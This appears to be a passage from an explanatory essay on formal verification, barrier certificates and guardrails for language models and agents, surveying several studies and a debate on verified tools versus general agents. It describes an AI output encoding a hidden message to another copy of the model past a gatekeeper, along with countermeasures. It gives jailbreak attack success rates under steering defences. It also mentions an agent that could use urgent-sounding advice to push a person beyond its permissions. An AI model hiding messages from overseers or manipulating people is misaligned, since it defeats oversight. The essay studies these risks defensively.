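A script can pass this check with a valid proof and still do damage. The list of owners may be out of date. Someone may save a new file between the check and the run. Another team's program may depend on a file that the specification lets the script delete because the first team owns it.

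The gap widens when the agent's work reaches beyond one store. In the online debate over Dickson's essay, a supporter of machine-checked software pointed out that proving a program does its own job correctly, even under attack, is very different from proving that it threatens nothing else. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a remote database server. To rule that out, the world model would have to include the code of every system the program might contact. An engineer can restrict the program to a few servers she has modelled, but the agent then becomes much less useful.

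A correct output can also carry a hidden message. If a million different scripts meet the specification, the choice among them can encode about 20 bits, which might be enough to signal something to another copy of the model. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The language model can then only give the one right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For the store, the engineer could ask for the script that deletes the fewest files, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry. The gatekeeper would also have to discard the proof after checking it, because the choice among possible proofs could carry a message too.

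### Language models that write certificates

The same division of labour works for barrier certificates. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions for 105 systems without randomness, and in some cases the controller as well. They gave the model the equations of motion and the starting and unsafe sets. Automatic solvers then checked the certificate conditions. Where the solvers failed, the model tried to write a proof in Lean, a language for mathematics whose proofs a small trusted program can check.

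In one example, a state with two coordinates starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller that pushes both coordinates back towards zero, together with the function

W = 1 − x<sub>1</sub>² − x<sub>2</sub>²,

which is positive inside the unit circle and negative outside it. The starting set lies inside the circle and the disc lies outside, so it only remained to prove that W rises wherever a trajectory touches the circle. No solver could settle this, because the equations contain a cosine and the state has no limits. The language model's third attempt at a Lean proof passed. On the circle, the controller's push raises W at a rate of at least 1, and the other terms subtract at most 0.7, so W rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

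The language model could write only the body of each proof and could not change the theorem. An audit rejected placeholders and extra assumptions. The method certified 81 of the 105 systems, compared with 63 when the model had a single attempt without feedback. Five older tools could handle 51 of the systems. Together they certified 11 of these under the exact conditions, while the new method certified 40. It also certified 8 of the 10 systems that *BarrierBench* (2025), an earlier project on certificates from language models, had left unsolved.

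Solvers, rather than Lean, settled 253 of the 296 conditions in the certificates, so anyone who relies on the results has to trust the solvers' code too. The controllers in these tests are also short formulas instead of large neural networks. The results are good evidence that a language model can help certify other systems, but they are not progress toward a certificate for the language model itself.

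### Barrier functions for text

Other groups have applied barrier functions and reachability directly to language models. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step its layers compute long lists of numbers called hidden states. Either the text so far or the hidden states can serve as the state of a dynamical system. The unsafe set is hard to define because nobody can write an equation for harmful text, so most groups train a classifier to recognise it.

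Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put a barrier filter on the output of Llama 3 and used a smaller language model to judge the text. They reported that the filter could steer the text with fewer interventions. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) presents the same approach, with the filter acting on each predicted token.

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) trained a network to predict from the hidden state at one layer whether a language model's text would turn offensive if the model continued without intervention. When the network predicted that it would, they nudged the hidden state. They used a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets to label responses as offensive or not. On Llama 2, the network flagged 98% of the responses that turned out offensive, but also 25% of those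 that didn't. Across five language models, the better version of the method made 54% to 85% of previously offensive responses inoffensive.

The tweet classifier also scored these results, so they measure how well the method satisfies the classifier. In one example, the language model had described a sexual assault on a child. After steering, its output was inoffensive but nonsensical, asking how the reader would feel in the shoes of a 5,000 mm snowstorm.

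*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also steers the hidden state at one layer, using a barrier function trained on safe and harmful responses. On the language model Gemma 2, steering cut the success rate of nine standard attack methods from 19.5% to zero. An attack that adapts to the defence still succeeded 53% of the time, down from 70%. The method worked much better on some other models, such as Ministral 8B, where it cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 74% to about 20%.

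Stronger steering stopped more attacks but also made the model less useful. At the strongest setting on Qwen2 1.5B, the adaptive attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless test prompts, up from 28%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

Tran and colleagues prove a theorem, but it covers only one small step at a time and assumes that the filter can move the hidden state in any direction. Under the theorem, if the state is already on the wrong side of the barrier, the violation shrinks by about 1% per token at the setting used for the main results, so halving it would take about 69 tokens. The theorem alone therefore can't explain the low attack rates. Tran and colleagues also state that the theorem depends on the learned barrier being correct and gives no worst-case guarantee for the text.

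### A proof about an idealised transformer

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) treats a transformer as a continuous-time system whose state consists of all its tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. The paper proves that controlling only the first token is enough to turn any function that meets mild assumptions into a control barrier function.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) build on this model in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. Time here means depth in the network, so a trajectory follows the tokens through the layers instead of through a conversation. The unsafe set contains every state in which a classifier scores the last token above a toxicity limit. An ordinary barrier function lets the score come arbitrarily close to the limit, where a small error could push it over. Singh and colleagues replace it with a function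 that grows without bound as the score approaches a fixed margin below the limit, and they prove that the score never enters the margin.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a toy transformer with two tokens that move around a circle, using a simple formula in place of a classifier. The score never crossed the limit in 150 trials, and its typical closest approach was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary barrier. But in two trials, the score entered the margin that the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously, while the simulation moves in steps. They think this difference is a plausible cause but haven't confirmed it.

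The theorem also allows corrections of any size and leaves out the separate layers and random choice of tokens in real language models. Singh and colleagues therefore state that their guarantees don't apply to the behaviour of a deployed model.

### Agents and real outcomes

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) defined the unsafe set by outcomes, which avoided the need for a learned judge. They trained a guardrail for agents in simulated driving and shopping. In driving, a failure is a collision or leaving the road, and in shopping, a basket that costs more than the user's budget. The guardrail reads a text description of the situation and estimates whether the agent's next action still leaves a way to stay safe. If not, it replaces the action.

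In the driving task, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the driving and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the car's true position succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, given the same task without special training and with minimal thinking time, succeeded in 39.5%. In the shopping task, the guardrail stayed within budget from seven of eight starting baskets, the same as GPT-4o. These improvements are empirical and are not supported by a proof. The guardrail's monitor missed 44% of the driving actions that its fallback could not recover from.

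| Work | State | Unsafe set | Learned judge? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | Text so far | Undesirable text | Yes | Measured improvement |
| Karnik and Bansal | Hidden state at one layer | Offensive text | Yes | Measured improvement |
| Tran and colleagues | Hidden state at one layer | Harmful responses | Yes | Measured improvement, with a theorem about single steps |
| Singh and colleagues | All tokens in an idealised transformer | Toxicity score above a limit | Yes, but a formula in the test | Proof about the idealised model |
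| Pandya and colleagues | Text description of the situation | Collisions, leaving the road, overspending | No | Measured improvement |

If a learned classifier judges whether text is safe, even a perfect proof would show only that the text stays within what the classifier labels safe. An attacker who fools the classifier could produce unsafe text without violating the theorem. A proof about real outcomes, such as whether a car has hit something, would be much more useful because anyone can observe them directly.

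The driving task also shows that the difficulty comes from how the state is represented. The car's true state is just three numbers, two for position and one for heading, which neural certificates can handle. But the guardrail receives the state as 370 tokens of text, which become about 379,000 numbers inside the network. If only safety matters, an engineer could leave the language model unchanged and put a barrier filter on the steering commands.

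### When proofs become cheap

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, the company Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its agents took 24 days, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

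These results weaken the old objection that formal proof takes too much specialist labour, although in both cases the agents had a published proof to follow. A certificate for a new system would have no such proof to start from. Making proofs less laborious could also help with certificates that can't be checked on a grid. A grid can't cover an unbounded plane, for example, but a short argument was enough to prove the cosine example. An AI system might likewise find a proof that uses the structure of a power system, generator by generator. Trained neural controllers often lack structure that a proof could use, so AI systems might help more by designing simpler controllers with short proofs than by proving properties of existing networks.

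Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the world model and the specification. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Mathematicians can compare that line with the formal version, and the theorem makes no claim about the physical world. The work on finite simple groups exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A proof checker is good at catching such errors because they break the chain from assumptions to conclusion, but it can't detect a false assumption, such as an out-of-date list of file owners.

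Suppose that writing proofs makes up 70% of the work of certifying a grid controller, and AI reduces that part to a hundredth of what it was. The total work falls to about 31% of the original, and nearly all of what remains is modelling and specification. AI systems can help there too, by drafting equations or pointing out odd consequences of a specification. But people still have to compare a model with measurements, because no program can check that it matches the world in the way that a program can check a proof from an untrusted system.

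Better proof search also makes mistakes in the specification more dangerous. A stronger system is more likely than a weak one to find a script that satisfies the wording but wrecks another team's work, and to prove that the script complies.

### Would verified tools replace general agents?

Ammann limits the approach to fields with solid science and without chaotic behaviour. The model can include human behaviour where individual differences average out, as in the fairly predictable electricity demand of a million households. She recommends the approach for grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because one user's reaction is much less predictable. Each application would be narrow, but she argues that one workflow could produce a great many of them, and that together they could cover a wide range of uses.

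One critic replied that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when arguing that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work would fit within Ammann's limits. The answer matters because companies will use uncertified agents for the rest.

Hatfield-Dodds expects the rest to be substantial. He likes the idea of AI systems that write verified software, but he doesn't think such software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will still have to deal with the risks of the learned systems they use for those tasks. He also considers a world of mere tools unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, written as commands for a robot.

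Omohundro answers that an AI system that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument on this point, because Omohundro's answer assumes that people can state their problems formally. Few could do that for "tidy up the shared store", let alone for a letter to a landlord, and general agents are popular partly because they don't require it.

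His argument about the loop is weaker where the machine has its own protection. If a robot carries out only commands that pass a verified barrier filter, it doesn't matter whether they come from a tool, an agent or a person. Omohundro agrees that turning a tool into an agent is trivial, so he wants the infrastructure to reject unproven commands. He adds that this will be harder if small models that run on phones become dangerous, because governments can regulate a few large data centres much more easily than millions of phones.

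For general agents, then, the surrounding system is the most promising thing to certify. File permissions, firewalls and barrier filters are small enough to analyse, and they don't have to be replaced whenever a company releases a new model. But they stop only the harmful actions that pass through them. In another experiment by Pandya and colleagues, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, and in one version the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent. To prevent a crash, the guardrail learned to stress the danger and put the safe action in capitals. An agent with other aims could use the same skill to get a person to do what the agent's own permissions don't allow.
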